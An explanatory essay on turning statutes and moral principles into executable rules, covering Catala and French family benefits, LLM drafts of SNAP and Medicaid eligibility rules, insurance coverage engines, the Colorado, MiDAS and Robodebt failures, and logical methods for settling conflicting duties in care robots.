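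Legislators usually state the general case first and add exceptions later, sometimes many pages later. Programmers usually test for the most specific case first, so they have to rearrange the law to write it as code, which makes the result hard for a lawyer to check. Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko (2021) introduced Catala, a programming language that keeps the order of the statute. Each paragraph of law appears in the file with its code directly underneath. They expect a programmer to write the code alongside a lawyer.

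One of their examples is the US tax rule on selling a main home. In general, the seller can exclude up to $250,000 of the gain from taxable income. A later paragraph of the rule raises the limit to $500,000 for married couples who file jointly and meet certain conditions. On a gain of $400,000, a single seller would pay tax on $150,000 and a qualifying couple would owe no tax on the gain.

#### A benefit rule with numbers

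The following rules are a simplified version of French family benefits, with invented amounts:

- B1: A family with a dependent child receives €150 a month.
- B2, an exception to B1: If the family's income is above €60,000 a year, it receives €75.
- B3, an exception to B2: If the family lives in an overseas territory and has only one child, it receives €150 whatever its income.

Suppose a couple with one child live on the island of Réunion and earn €70,000. B1 gives them €150. Their income triggers B2, which would reduce this to €75, but B3 also applies and outranks B2, so they receive €150. The same family in Lyon would receive €75.

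A programmer can get this wrong in two ways. If they leave out B3, the family on Réunion receives €75 a month and loses €900 a year, with no sign of a mistake. If they include B3 but make it an exception to B1, with no priority over B2, two exceptions apply at once and Catala stops with an error, even when both would give the same amount. The error prevents an unnoticed underpayment, but the family has to wait until somebody settles the priority.

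Catala writes such a definition as

⟨e₁, …, eₙ | condition : result⟩

where e₁ to eₙ are the exceptions. If exactly one exception applies, its value is the answer. If none applies and the condition holds, the answer is the general result. If none applies and the condition fails, there is no value. If two or more apply, there is a conflict. An exception can have exceptions of its own, which is how B3 comes to outrank B2:

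⟨ ⟨ ⟨overseas and one child : €150⟩ | income above €60,000 : €75 ⟩ | true : €150 ⟩

Sometimes a law doesn't specify which of its rules takes priority. *CUTECat* (Goutagny, Fromherz and Monat, 2024) gives the example of a 20% income tax with a 10% rate for households earning no more than $10,000 and a 15% rate for those with three or more children. A household with three children and an income of $8,000 would owe $800 at the first reduced rate and $1,200 at the second. A programmer working alone would probably pick one without telling anybody. Catala makes the conflict explicit, and a lawyer or legislator then has to resolve it.

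#### What happened with real benefits

Merigoux and colleagues wrote the whole French family benefits calculation in Catala. The program is based on 27 articles of the Social Security Code and on executive orders, and is about 1,500 lines long, including the text of the law. It is used in an online simulator that advises families, but not to pay benefits.

The results matched those of the official government simulator, except that the simulator couldn't handle a child in the care of social services. To check that case, the researchers read the simulator's source code, which is part of the open-source project OpenFisca. They found that it ignored the exemption from the income cap for single-child families overseas, the real counterpart of B3. OpenFisca's developers corrected the error. *Closing the Loop* (2026) places it in the production software of the agency that pays the benefits, but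 the Catala paper reports it only in OpenFisca. The error is evidence that careful formalisation can expose an omission, but not that families received the wrong payments. The researchers also found it by reading the code, after comparing the results had failed to reveal it.

Housing benefits are a harder case, with more than 5.5 million recipients, about €18 billion a year in payments and six methods of calculation (Merigoux 2022). Goutagny and colleagues ran an automatic test generator on a Catala version of these rules, which is 19,655 lines long, including the legal text. The generator produced 186,390 test cases in under seven hours of computing time. Such tests can find crashes, gaps and clashes between exceptions, but a lawyer still has to determine the right payment in each case.

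Merigoux and colleagues ran a small test of how well lawyers can do that, using 18 French law students with no programming experience. They showed the students Catala code for the home-sale rule, with a planted error that reversed a comparison. After a 15-minute question session, seven students said they could certify that the code matched the law exactly. Only two of the seven had spotted the error. Merigoux and colleagues found this encouraging after a two-hour introduction, and the students didn't know US tax law, but the error that the other five missed would change who qualified.

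*Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* (2026), which tests rules on the status of small and medium-sized companies in Korea, notes that earlier projects mostly checked programs against the administration's own code, a calculator or the researchers' own encodings. If the agency has misread the law, a program that repeats the mistake will pass a test against the agency's code. Independent records of real outcomes are a stronger check, particularly when the law has changed and different versions apply to different people.

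### Welfare eligibility: language models as translators

Writing law as code takes time. Merigoux and colleagues needed four two-hour sessions with tax lawyers to cover about 15% of the home-sale section. A language model might write the first draft much faster. The Beeck Center at Georgetown University and its partners tested this between June 2024 and February 2025, and published the results as Digital Government Hub's *AI-Powered Rules as Code*. They used two US programmes whose rules vary by state: SNAP, which helps people buy food, and Medicaid, which provides health coverage. In most of the work, a model turned a policy manual into a draft summary, rule or program. Developers and policy staff would have to review the draft before any agency used it to assess applicants.

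In the first experiment, ChatGPT, Gemini and GPT-4o answered eligibility questions without being given any policy documents. Two people who were not experts in state policy scored the answers from 1 to 5. The models averaged between 4.1 and 4.3 for being current and specific to the state, but only 2.8 to 3.0 for completeness. Scores for being current were lowest when a question gave an income and asked whether the person qualified. Wrong answers often sounded confident.

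In the second, GPT-4o could search the official manuals and gave 228 answers covering six states for each programme. Average accuracy was above 4 in every state. Completeness was much lower and fell to 1.74 for SNAP in Georgia. One answer about who qualifies for SNAP there began with an age range of 53 to 59 and included voluntary enrolment in a work programme, so a 30-year-old parent who relied on it might never apply.

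The third experiment asked GPT-4o to fill in a template of SNAP rules for Georgia, Pennsylvania and Texas. From memory, it scored 0% on income limits and asset limits in all three states, but did well on rules that are the same nationwide. With access to the manuals, it filled in every category correctly except certification periods in Georgia, deductions in Pennsylvania and monthly allotments in Texas. The Georgia error occurred because the relevant passage was missing from the document collection. GPT-4o supplied a value anyway, when it should have reported that it had found none.

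In the last experiment, GPT-4o wrote a program to determine whether a SNAP applicant in Georgia had to register for work. The researchers compared three ways of asking:

- A short prompt with the policy text produced a program that gave wrong results and sometimes crashed, because it relied on a fact about school attendance that it had never collected.
- A detailed prompt produced the best program, though its results were only partly correct.
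- A chain of steps, from summary to outline to code, produced a program that didn't run.

The chain mishandled exceptions. The summary said that people aged 51 to 59 had to register but left out the exemptions for those who are medically unfit or caring for a child under six, which would burden people who are legally exempt. The outline then exempted every carer without checking whom they cared for, which would excuse people who are not exempt. Both mistakes involve the kind of exception that programmers have to write out in Catala.

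GPT-4o is now an old model, and current ones would probably write working code for a task this small. The missing passage is a more lasting problem, because a better model would still need the right document to apply a state's current income limit. Outsiders also have little to check such programs against. When the report appeared in March 2025, no US government agency had published its eligibility code as open source.

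### Insurance coverage

*From Policy to Logic for Efficient and Interpretable Coverage Assessment* (Pokharel, Hassanzadeh and Agrawal, 2026) presents a hybrid system that helps determine whether a health insurance plan covers a given procedure. The system takes a standard billing code, a short description of the procedure and the text of the plan. It returns a matching rule, such as one that covers maternity services, and the features of the procedure that triggered it. A human reviewer then makes the decision.

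The system first uses a trained search model to find the passages in a plan that govern coverage. About 20 professional coders labelled its training examples, because ordinary search tends to return passages that are on topic but don't settle whether something is covered. For an insulin pump, ordinary search might return advice on managing diabetes when the decisive clause is under medical equipment. Next, GPT-4.1 describes each procedure with true-or-false features and turns the passages into rules. Finally, a conventional rule engine matches the features to the rules, with no further use of a language model.

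The test covered 814 procedure codes under each of seven plans, with human determinations as the standard:

| Method | Text supplied | Accuracy | Cost for 11,000 codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule engine | Selected passages | 87% | $22 |
| GPT-4.1 | Whole plan | 82% | $38,720 |
| GPT-4.1 | Selected passages | 92% | $9,680 |
| GPT-5-mini | Selected passages | 94% | $4,840 |
| o3 | Selected passages | 94% | $9,680 |

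These costs exclude about $2,680 to train the search model, which every method using selected passages needs. The rule engine was more accurate than GPT-4.1 only when GPT-4.1 had to read the whole plan. All three language models were more accurate than the rule engine when given the same passages, so its advantage over GPT-4.1 came more from the better search than from the logic.

Pokharel and colleagues argue for the rules because of their lower cost and traceability. The cost argument is weak once errors are taken into account. If the accuracy figures held for 11,000 codes, GPT-5-mini would cost about $4,800 more than the rule engine but make about 770 fewer errors. That is roughly $6 per error avoided, which is very little compared with the harm of a wrongly refused operation.

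Traceability is a better reason, but it has limits here. In 73.5% of the errors, a rule with faulty logic fired, usually because GPT-4.1 had left out a relevant feature when writing it, so the reviewer would see a tidy explanation for a wrong answer. In the other 26.5%, no rule fired, so the reviewer would at least know that something was missing. The features also describe the procedure and not the patient, so the system can't assess whether this patient needs the treatment, and a reviewer who simply accepted its answer wouldn't assess that either.

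### Clinical ethics and conduct at work

Clinical ethics advice is the least developed of these uses. MedEthEx (the next section explains its learning method) is an early prototype for cases such as a patient who refuses treatment that could help. A health worker scores how far each option would satisfy or violate duties such as respecting autonomy and avoiding harm. Most of the ethical judgment goes into these scores. The program then recommends accepting the refusal or trying again to persuade the patient, and the health worker decides.

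Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi, in *Learning Answer Set Programming Rules For Ethical Machines*, propose a similar tool for judging employees. Managers supply exchanges between staff and customers, labelled ethical or unethical, and the program learns rules for judging new ones. In their example, it learns that an answer is unethical if it uses a sensitive slogan that isn't relevant, such as calling a product environmentally friendly when the customer asked about something else. Four of the five labelled answers behind this rule are placeholders, so the example illustrates the method but doesn't test how well it judges real staff. The program is meant to help managers monitor employees, and an employee would need some way to argue that the slogan was relevant.

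### Systems that harmed people at scale

Errors in ordinary rule-based software have already harmed large numbers of people. More than half of Canada's federal civil servants had pay problems under the Phoenix payroll system, according to Goutagny and colleagues. The government expected Phoenix to save $70 million a year but faced $2.2 billion in unplanned costs. France's military payroll system underpaid some families and overpaid others, who were told years later to return the money. Merigoux and colleagues mention military spouses who received a payment of 3 cents.

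Four separate faults can produce such harm, and they need different remedies:

- A rule in the program misstates the law.
- The program applies a correct rule to wrong data.
- The program draws an inference from correct data that the law doesn't permit.
- People have no usable way to contest the result.

#### Colorado, Michigan and Australia

The main problem with Colorado's benefits system, which the state launched in September 2004 to handle Medicaid, food stamps and other welfare, was that it had wrong rules. The legal scholar Danielle Citron reports in *Technological Due Process* (2008) that programmers had put more than 900 incorrect rules into it by April 2007. One denied Medicaid to patients with breast or cervical cancer by applying income and asset limits that the law did not authorise. Another ended food stamps for people with past drug problems, contrary to Colorado law.

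Michigan's system, MiDAS, accused people of unemployment benefit fraud. The state agency later reviewed 22,427 accusations that MiDAS had made without human involvement between October 2013 and August 2015, and found that 93% were wrong. In *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics*, which a federal appeals court considered in 2019, claimants alleged that the program spread a person's earnings over a whole quarter, so someone who had earned money before losing a job could appear to have been working while on benefit. They also alleged that the agency sent questionnaires to online accounts people no longer checked, and that the program treated a failure to reply within ten days as grounds for finding fraud. Penalties could reach four times the alleged overpayment.

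Australia's Robodebt scheme used a similar inference. It divided a person's annual income from tax records by 26 and compared the result with the income that person had reported each fortnight while on benefits. Suppose someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for the first half of the year, then lost the job and correctly reported no income for the second half. Their annual income of A$26,000 averages A$1,000 a fortnight, so the program would calculate A$1,000 of undeclared income for each of the 13 fortnights on benefits, and the government would demand money back.

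The error in this example is inferring fortnightly income from an annual total, because entitlement depended on what the person earned in each fortnight. The tax record and the arithmetic are both correct. Recipients then had to disprove the debt, often with payslips from years before. Some also complained that the system had counted one job twice because the employer's name differed between two records, which is a separate fault in the data.

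In November 2019 the Federal Court declared, with the government's consent, that a debt based on averaging in this way was not valid. In its 2021 judgment approving a class-action settlement, the court said the government had unlawfully asserted about A$1.76 billion in debts against some 433,000 people. The government had collected about A$751 million of this from 381,000 of them.

#### What formal methods could have caught

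Formal methods would have helped most in Colorado. If each rule had appeared next to the paragraph of law it implemented, a lawyer would have had a fair chance of noticing that the cancer patients' asset limit had no legal source. Automatic tests could also have found contradictions and gaps in the rules. But as the law students' trial suggests, neither method is guaranteed to find a rule that is wrong but consistent with all the others.

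Wrong data are harder to catch with logic. A program can reject a birth date in the future or flag two jobs with identical earnings, but it can't detect a false income that is plausible.

A solver determines whether a set of statements can all be true. It could have exposed the flaw in Robodebt's averaging at once if somebody had asked it whether a person can have an annual income of A$26,000 and a fortnight of no income. It would have returned a case like the one above as a counterexample. If the engineers had instead tried to prove that the program matched its specification, they would have succeeded without finding the flaw, because the specification included averaging.

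Formal methods can also check some procedural protections. Model checking could have established whether MiDAS could go from an unanswered questionnaire to a fraud finding without a human decision. It couldn't have shown whether claimants would see the questionnaire unless the model included the possibility of abandoned accounts.

In the Robodebt case, a solver's counterexample would have added little to what the department already knew, so the lack of such a technique was not the main problem. The royal commission that investigated the scheme found in 2023 that government lawyers had advised in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging in this way was not consistent with social security law. The proposal that ministers approved in 2015 did not disclose this. From 2017, members of the tribunal that hears benefit appeals ruled against debts based on averaging, and the department neither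 appealed those rulings nor stopped the practice.

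## Turning moral principles into rules and settling conflicts between them

When the designers of a care robot have no statute to work from, they usually start from principles such as "autonomy" and "dignity", which don't specify when the robot should open a curtain. They can derive rules from these principles or have a program learn rules from cases that people have already judged. With either method, some of the rules will conflict, and somebody has to decide how the robot should act when they do.

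### From a principle to a SLEEC rule

Townsend, Paterson and colleagues (2022), in *From Pluralistic Normative Principles to Autonomous-Agent Rules*, set out the method on which later work on SLEEC rules builds. A group that includes users, carers, lawyers and engineers works through five stages:

1. They choose the principles that matter for this machine in this setting.
2. They find a proxy for each principle, meaning something concrete that can stand in for it. They match the proxies to what the machine can sense and do, and write simple first rules.
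3. They look for ways in which each rule could damage another principle.
4. They decide which principle matters more in that situation.
5. They add an exception to the rule and take the longer rule back to stage 3.

The worked example is the curtain rule described earlier. Respect for autonomy gives the basic rule, and privacy adds the exception for an undressed user. On the next pass, the group notices that refusing might itself cause serious distress, and adds the second exception. Townsend and colleagues point out that more exceptions could follow. At night with the lights off, for example, the robot could open the curtains without exposing anyone.

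*Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* applies the method to ALMI, a prototype home robot for a person with mild cognitive and physical impairments. ALMI helps its user cook pasta and calls for help after a fall or a fire. Its designers chose these tasks with potential users and carers at an Alzheimer's centre in Barcelona. One principle, respect for the user's autonomy, becomes a rule in three steps:

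- The proxy for autonomy is that the user assents to the call for help.
- The proxy becomes a sensed condition, humanAssents, which is true or false depending on what the robot's voice recognition picks up.
- The condition goes into a rule about what the robot does after a fall.

A SLEEC rule has the form "when *trigger* and *condition* then *response* within *time limit*, unless *defeater* then *other response*". The trigger is an event, such as a smoke alarm. The condition tests values that the robot can read. The condition, the time limit and the defeater are all optional, and if a defeater has no response of its own, the rule simply lapses when the defeater holds. Two of ALMI's rules, in their first version, break down as follows (the numbers are ALMI's own and have nothing to do with the rules about Rosa's health data):

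| Rule | Trigger | Response | Time limit | Defeater and its response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R2 | SmokeDetectorAlarm | CallEmergencySupport | 2 minutes | None |
| R3 | HumanOnFloor | CallEmergencySupport | 4 minutes | If humanAssents is false, CallEmergencySupport is forbidden for 4 minutes |

Under R3, a robot that finds its user on the floor must call for help within four minutes. If the user doesn't assent, it must not call during those four minutes. Automated checks later found faults in both the pair and R3, but some of what was lost in turning principles into rules is visible without them. Autonomy is a person's control over her own life, while humanAssents records only her answer to one question. It has the same value for a user who has thought about it and wants no fuss as for one who is concussed and says she's fine. Somebody also had to pick the four-minute limit, since it doesn't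 come from any principle. Townsend and colleagues accept this kind of loss, and say that a set of rules about privacy captures certain key features of privacy but not the whole of it.

Even the word "unless" needs a decision. Troquard, De Sanctis and colleagues (2024), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules*, translate "φ unless ψ, in which case χ" into ordinary logic as (¬ψ → φ) ∧ (ψ → χ). Let a mean that the user asks, d that she is dressed and h that she is highly distressed. The curtain rule then becomes:

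(a ∧ d → open) ∧ (a ∧ ¬d ∧ ¬h → keep closed and explain) ∧ (a ∧ ¬d ∧ h → open)

In this translation, the exception for distress counts only if the user is also undressed. In the SLEEC language that ALMI's designers use, the last exception that holds determines the response, whether or not the earlier one holds. The two readings agree about the curtains, but they would differ if the last exception were "unless the user is highly distressed, in which case call a nurse". For a user who is dressed and highly distressed, the formula would then require opening the curtains, while the SLEEC rule would require calling a nurse. The carers who approved the sentence would probably not know that they had a choice between the two readings.

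### Learning rules from scored cases

Townsend and colleagues take their list of basic duties from the philosopher W. D. Ross, who held that duties such as keeping promises and avoiding harm are all real, but any of them can give way to a stronger one. Ross relied on intuition to decide which is stronger. Anderson, Anderson and Armen (2006), in *An Approach to Computing Ethics*, tried to replace that intuition with a procedure learned from cases. Their program, MedEthEx, advises health workers on whether to accept a patient's refusal of treatment or try again to change the patient's mind.

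The user scores each action on three duties. The scores for avoiding harm and for doing good run from −2, a serious violation, to +2, full satisfaction. The score for respecting autonomy is −1 for trying again to change the patient's mind, +1 for accepting a refusal that isn't fully autonomous, and +2 for accepting one that is. A refusal is fully autonomous if the patient understands the situation and is free of outside pressure and of internal constraints such as pain or irrational fear. Three levels of possible harm, three of lost benefit and two of autonomy give 18 cases.

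In one training case, a patient with incurable cancer refuses chemotherapy that would give him a few more months, because he has convinced himself that he has no cancer. Trying again to persuade him scores +1 for avoiding harm, +1 for doing good and −1 for autonomy. Accepting his refusal scores −1, −1 and +1. The ethicists judged that the doctor should try again, so the program subtracts the scores of the worse action from those of the better one and stores the differences (+2, +2 and −2). It also stores the reverse (−2, −2 and +2) as an example of a wrong preference.

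The program then uses inductive logic programming, a technique that searches for logical rules that cover every right example and no wrong one. From the cancer case it learned to prefer an action that is at least 1 point better at avoiding harm and at most 2 points worse for autonomy. The difference in doing good can be anything. Four training cases produced four such clauses, and an action is preferable if it satisfies any one of them:

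| What the patient refuses, and why | Right action | Avoiding harm | Doing good | Autonomy | Clause learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A life-saving antibiotic, on long-held religious grounds | Accept | −4 | −4 | +3 | Autonomy at least +3 |
| A drug that eases some symptoms, because of a false rumour | Accept | 0 | −2 | +2 | Harm at least −1, good at least −3, autonomy at least −1 |
| Chemotherapy, in denial about the cancer | Try again | +2 | +2 | −2 | Harm at least +1, autonomy at least −2 |
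| Safe surgery on a disfiguring growth, apparently from depression | Try again | 0 | +4 | −2 | Good at least +3, autonomy at least −2 |

Together the clauses cover the other 14 cases. Under them, the health worker should challenge a refusal if it isn't fully autonomous and accepting it would either cause some harm or lose a large benefit. Nobody wrote this rule beforehand, and a merit of the method is that a clinician can read the rule and disagree with it.

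But scoring a case is harder than applying the learned principle to it. In the surgery case, the doctor believes the patient is refusing because of depression. If another doctor thinks the patient has simply made peace with his appearance, accepting the refusal scores +2 for autonomy instead of +1. The difference in favour of accepting then rises to +3, the clause from the antibiotic case applies, and the program recommends accepting. This one-point change reverses the advice, and the program cannot determine which doctor is right.

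Anderson and Anderson (2014), in *GenEth*, extended the method to fields where nobody has listed the relevant duties. An ethicist enters one case at a time and names the features that matter. If two cases have identical scores but opposite verdicts, the program reports a contradiction, and the ethicist has to find a feature that separates them or use a finer scale. To learn, the program starts with a principle so general that every preference satisfies it, right or wrong. It raises the minimum scores until no wrong preference satisfies the principle, and adds a further clause whenever this excludes a right one.

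In one GenEth example, a car can take control from its driver. It should do so if the driver is speeding for no apparent reason, but not if he is speeding to get a passenger to hospital. From these and four other cases, GenEth learned five clauses. Under one of them, an action is preferable to another if it keeps closer to the speed limit and is at most one point worse at preventing imminent harm.

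Five ethicists mostly agreed with GenEth's answers in a small test, but Anderson and Anderson acknowledge that six cases leave large gaps. One clause ranks any action that keeps the car in its lane better above the alternative, whatever else happens. Another does the same for any action that better prevents imminent harm. Suppose a driver swerves out of his lane to avoid a child, and the car would steer back if it took control. Taking control is better for staying in the lane and leaving the driver alone is better for preventing harm, so the principle ranks each action above the other. An ethicist would have to think of this case and enter it before the program could correct the principle.

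### Why plain deontic logic breaks down

Suppose that Rosa, the care-home resident, refuses a medicine. Missing it will probably do her severe harm, and she seems confused today. Let T stand for "the robot tries again to persuade her". The duty to protect her health gives O T, and the duty to respect her refusal gives O¬T. With the axiom that nothing is both obligatory and forbidden, the trouble follows in a few lines:

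1. O T (her health)
2. O¬T (her refusal)
3. O T → ¬O¬T (the axiom)
4. ¬O¬T (from 1 and 3)

Lines 2 and 4 contradict each other, and in classical logic any statement follows from a contradiction. If X is any statement, such as "the robot must lock Rosa's door", line 2 implies "O¬T or X", because an "or" statement needs only one true part. Line 4 rules out O¬T, which leaves X. A robot that acts on whatever it can prove could therefore prove both that it must lock the door and that it must not.

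Removing the axiom doesn't help much. Standard deontic logic also combines separate obligations into one, so the robot would have a single obligation both to try again and not to, O(T ∧ ¬T). In this logic, if something is obligatory, so is whatever follows from it. Since everything follows from the contradiction T ∧ ¬T, every act becomes obligatory.

A second failure needs no dilemma at all, only a broken rule. The philosopher Roderick Chisholm published the puzzle in 1963, and Bringsjord and colleagues had it in mind when they warned that breaches of duty could produce contradictions in a hospital. Suppose a care robot should not enter a bathroom while someone is using it. If it stays outside, it should keep quiet, because a voice at the door would startle the person. If it does go in, it should announce itself. It has gone in. With e for "the robot enters" and a for "the robot announces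 itself", a natural translation is:

- C1: O¬e
- C2: O(¬e → ¬a)
- C3: e → O a
- C4: e

C1 and C2 imply O¬a, so the robot must keep quiet. C3 and C4 imply Oa, so it must announce itself. The four English sentences are consistent, but their translations into logic contradict each other.

Rewording the translation creates another problem, because it makes an informative rule trivial. If C2 becomes ¬e → O¬a, C4 already implies it, because ordinary logic counts a conditional as true whenever its "if" part is false. If C3 becomes O(e → a), C1 already implies it, just as C1 implies that the robot ought to play music if it enters.

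Logicians can avoid this with a conditional obligation, written O(a | e), which means that announcing is obligatory given that the robot has entered. To evaluate it, the program needs a ranking of situations, which somebody has to supply. Here, staying out quietly ranks highest, followed by entering with an announcement and then entering without one.

SLEEC rules avoid the contradiction more simply. The rule "When BathroomEntered then AnnounceSelf" applies once the robot has entered the bathroom, and it doesn't refer to an ideal world in which the robot stayed outside. Troquard and colleagues' translation also avoids the contradiction, because it treats "obliged to open the curtains" and "obliged not to open them" as two unrelated statements. As a result, the program can derive both without flagging a conflict, unless an engineer adds a line that rules out the pair.

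### Four ways to settle Rosa's case

#### Priorities and defeaters

The simplest remedy is to write the answer into the rule. Rosa's robot might have the rule "when MedicineRefused then AcceptRefusal, unless (severeRisk and confused) then TryAgain". Both conditions hold, so the robot tries again. The rule is quick to run, and a nurse can read it.

It also covers only what its writers foresaw. Suppose Rosa refuses because a night nurse has already given her the medicine, and she's too confused to explain this clearly. The same rule makes the robot press a second dose on her. No conflict appears, because no rule mentions double doses.

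#### Horty's logic of reasons

The philosopher John Horty treats a reason as a default rule, which supports its conclusion unless something stronger opposes it. Dargasz (2025), in *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, built this logic into a learning agent. Rosa's case needs two defaults:

- δ₁: severe risk → try again
- δ₂: refusal → accept

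The program also needs the fact that the robot can't do both. It then searches for a set containing exactly the defaults that pass three tests. A default must be triggered, meaning that its "if" part is true. It must not be conflicted, meaning that nothing else in the set contradicts its conclusion. And it must not be defeated, meaning that no triggered default of higher priority contradicts it.

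If neither default has priority, δ₁ and δ₂ are each an acceptable set on their own. The logic allows this tie to be read either as two duties, one of which the robot must fail, or as a single duty to do one or the other. Neither reading makes everything obligatory, as conflicting duties do in standard deontic logic. If people rank δ₁ above δ₂, δ₂ is defeated, only the set containing δ₁ remains, and the robot tries again.

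Dargasz's agent learns its default rules and their ranking by being corrected. In the test scenario, it must deliver a package across a bridge. It could knock people into the river, and others have already fallen in. At first it has no moral rules and walks past a drowning person. A "moral judge" then tells it which duty it missed and the reason for that duty. The agent adds this as a new default rule and ranks it above those it was following. If two duties still tie, it picks one at random rather than doing nothing.

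In initial tests, the agent learned reasons in this way and acted on them. The judge was a rule-based program, so the tests show that an agent can learn rules someone has already written, but they did not test whether a panel of carers would give it consistent rules.

A correction may also apply more widely than the judge intends. If the judge tells Rosa's robot to try again "because of the severe risk", severe risk will outrank refusal for everybody, including the patient who declines an antibiotic on religious grounds. To prevent this, the judge would have to include Rosa's confusion in the reason. Until the first correction, the robot decides by chance whether to press her.

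#### Weighted argumentation

*Weighted Assumption Based Argumentation to reason about ethical principles and actions* (Baldi, D'Asaro and colleagues, 2025) works through almost the same case, in which a care robot's patient refuses medication. The program builds an argument for each course of action. The argument from doing good concludes that the robot should give the medicine. Because the patient refuses it, this conclusion attacks the assumption that the robot respects her autonomy. The argument from autonomy concludes that the robot should not give the medicine, which attacks the assumption that the robot does good.

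Baldi and colleagues assign weights to the facts but not to the principles. In their example, the risk of physical harm is 7 out of 10 and the strength of the refusal of the medicine is 9. An argument is as strong as its weakest fact, so the argument for giving the medicine gets 7 and the argument for withholding it gets 9. The program reports that each principle can be upheld alone, and that upholding both means tolerating an inconsistency of 7. The result slightly favours withholding the medicine, but the choice is left to a person.

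Presenting the options to a person is sensible, but the program scores risk and reluctance on the same scale. Comparing a risk of 7 with a reluctance of 9 therefore amounts to weighing health against autonomy, even though neither principle has a number. If the patient had refused more mildly, at 6, the program would have favoured giving her the medicine, so patients who refuse more forcefully would keep their autonomy more often.

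The example patient also has reduced mental capacity, which raises her risk score, but the program still gives her refusal full weight. By contrast, if a health worker judged the same refusal to be less than fully autonomous, MedEthEx would recommend another attempt at persuasion, based on its learned principle. Both programs are readable and logically sound, but they give different advice about much the same patient because their designers made different decisions about how reduced capacity affects the weight of a refusal.

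#### Fuzzy degrees

Fuzzy logic lets a statement be partly true, with a value between 0 and 1. Assadi and Inverardi (2026), in *Fuzzy Representation of Norms*, apply it to the curtain rule. In their example, a user scores each kind of clothing by how dressed it makes her, such as 1 for a dress, 0.5 for trousers or a skirt, 0.4 for a top and 0.1 for socks. She counts as dressed when the total reaches 0.8, so the robot may open the curtains if she is wearing a top and trousers, which add up to 0.9, but not if she is wearing only a top.

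Calculating the user's distress takes more work. The program grades age, blood pressure, heart rate and temperature on three levels each, which makes 81 combinations, and somebody has to assign low, medium or high distress to every one. The program then averages the assigned levels, giving more weight to the combinations that best fit the user's readings. In the paper's example, the result is 0.635, which is above the 0.6 threshold for "highly distressed", so the robot opens the curtains even though the user is undressed.

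The same technique could grade Rosa's risk and her confusion, but it would not settle the conflict in her case. In the curtain rule, the order of the exceptions already ranked high distress above privacy, and the fuzzy score determines only whether the exception applies. A designer who uses fuzzy degrees still needs one of the other remedies to settle conflicts.

#### What people have to supply

In all four methods, people have to supply the moral priorities. The methods differ in the form those priorities take and in how easily someone else can see that people supplied them.

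| Method | What it needs in advance | Who supplies it in the published designs |
|---|---|---|
| Priorities and defeaters | Every exception, and the order in which exceptions apply | Stakeholders, working with engineers |
| Horty's reasons | Reasons and a ranking, at the outset or through corrections | A moral judge, such as a group of stakeholders |
| Weighted argumentation | Rules, a weight for each fact, and a limit on tolerable inconsistency | Experts write the rules, a risk program or a person weighs the facts, and the user sets the limit |
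| Fuzzy degrees | Scores, a table of combinations, and thresholds | The user for clothing, and designers drawing on medical ranges for distress |

For a robot in a care home, an explicit order of exceptions is probably the best starting point, because a relative or an inspector can find the line that put Rosa's health above her refusal. A threshold of 0.6 also reflects a moral decision, but few people would recognise it as one.

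### Whether morality can be written as rules

Some critics think it is a mistake to turn moral principles into rules, because moral judgment can't be reduced to them. They argue partly that words such as "undressed", "distressed" and "emergency" are open-textured, meaning that they have clear cases but no fixed boundary. Careful editing can remove ordinary ambiguity. In the curtain rule, for example, the user "tells" the robot to open the curtains and the robot "tells" the user why it won't, and Troquard and colleagues replace these with "asks" and "says". But no such edit settles whether a woman in a nightgown is undressed. The fuzzy method scores sleepwear at 0.8, which barely counts as dressed, but another user might be mortified to be seen in it. Using a number is an improvement because the user can see the boundary and move it, but it doesn't show where the boundary should be.

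Particularists make a deeper objection, that a fact that favours an action in one situation can count against it in another, so no finite list of principles captures what a person with good moral judgement knows. Suppose Rosa asks the robot not to mention her fall. Her request is a reason to keep quiet if she's embarrassed, but a reason to speak up if she's afraid of a carer who pushed her. A programmer can add an exception for fear of a carer, but the particularist will then describe another case that the rules get wrong.

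Townsend and colleagues largely concede this. They cite Alan Turing's remark that no set of rules can cover every conceivable circumstance, and Horty's that nobody has ever presented a satisfactory rule with all its exceptions built in. They propose to stop adding exceptions to a rule when further work no longer increases confidence in it, rather than try to complete it. That is a reasonable way to finish a project, but it relies on the confidence of the people working on the rule, who may be confident because none of them has thought of the next case.

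Defenders reply that a machine with a narrow job needs only a few rules. MedEthEx is the best evidence for this, since its domain has only 18 cases and anyone can check them all. The reply also works for ALMI's smoke alarm rule, because few facts could make it wrong to call for help about a fire. It works less well for the dressing robot, whose task is narrow but can be interrupted by almost anything, including a fall, a panic attack or a visitor walking in. The curtain rule needed two exceptions from the start, and a third was still missing.

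Whether limited rules work depends on how many facts can change the right answer, and a short job description doesn't limit that number. MedEthEx has only 18 cases because a health worker has already reduced the patient's situation to a few scores. A robot alone with Rosa at night has nobody to do this. Limited rules therefore suit machines that advise a person, or that can reach one quickly when a case looks unusual, but they are a poor fit for machines that must handle whatever comes up.

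Olson (2026), in *Formalizing Kantian Ethics*, answers the critics differently, by encoding a test instead of a list of dos and don'ts. Olson objects that such lists ignore an agent's purpose and assume that people can write out their moral intuitions in advance. For example, a bare rule against causing harm would condemn a surgeon who cuts into a willing patient. The test formalises Immanuel Kant's principle that people should act only on maxims that they could will as a universal law. A maxim is a personal policy that combines an action with a purpose. The program replaces the names in the maxim with variables, models a case in which everyone with that purpose acts the same way, and checks whether the action would still achieve the purpose.

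In Olson's main example, Karli wants money to travel and considers borrowing it from Jan on a false promise to repay. If everyone who wanted travel money made false promises, nobody would believe them and Karli's promise wouldn't get her the money, so her maxim is impermissible. The program can reach this verdict without a built-in rule against lying, but somebody has to supply the fact that people stop believing promises that everyone breaks. The verdict also depends on how the maxim describes the action. Olson leaves circumstances out of maxims for now, because people could tailor them to get the verdict they want.

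The test would probably not help Rosa. If every carer pressed patients to take their medicine, doing so would still protect the patients' health, so the maxim passes. Her refusal does not affect the result. Olson formalises only one of Kant's formulations, and another, which forbids treating people merely as means, might protect her better.

### Who has the authority to write the rules

Even if a rule can be written, reasonable people may disagree about what it should be. Anderson and Anderson would have machines follow principles that a consensus of ethicists supports, and make no decisions where ethicists disagree. This is cautious, but a robot at Rosa's bedside can't abstain, because doing nothing in effect accepts her refusal. Ethicists also have no mandate from the people who live with the machine, and may all agree on a decision that the residents of a particular home would not choose.

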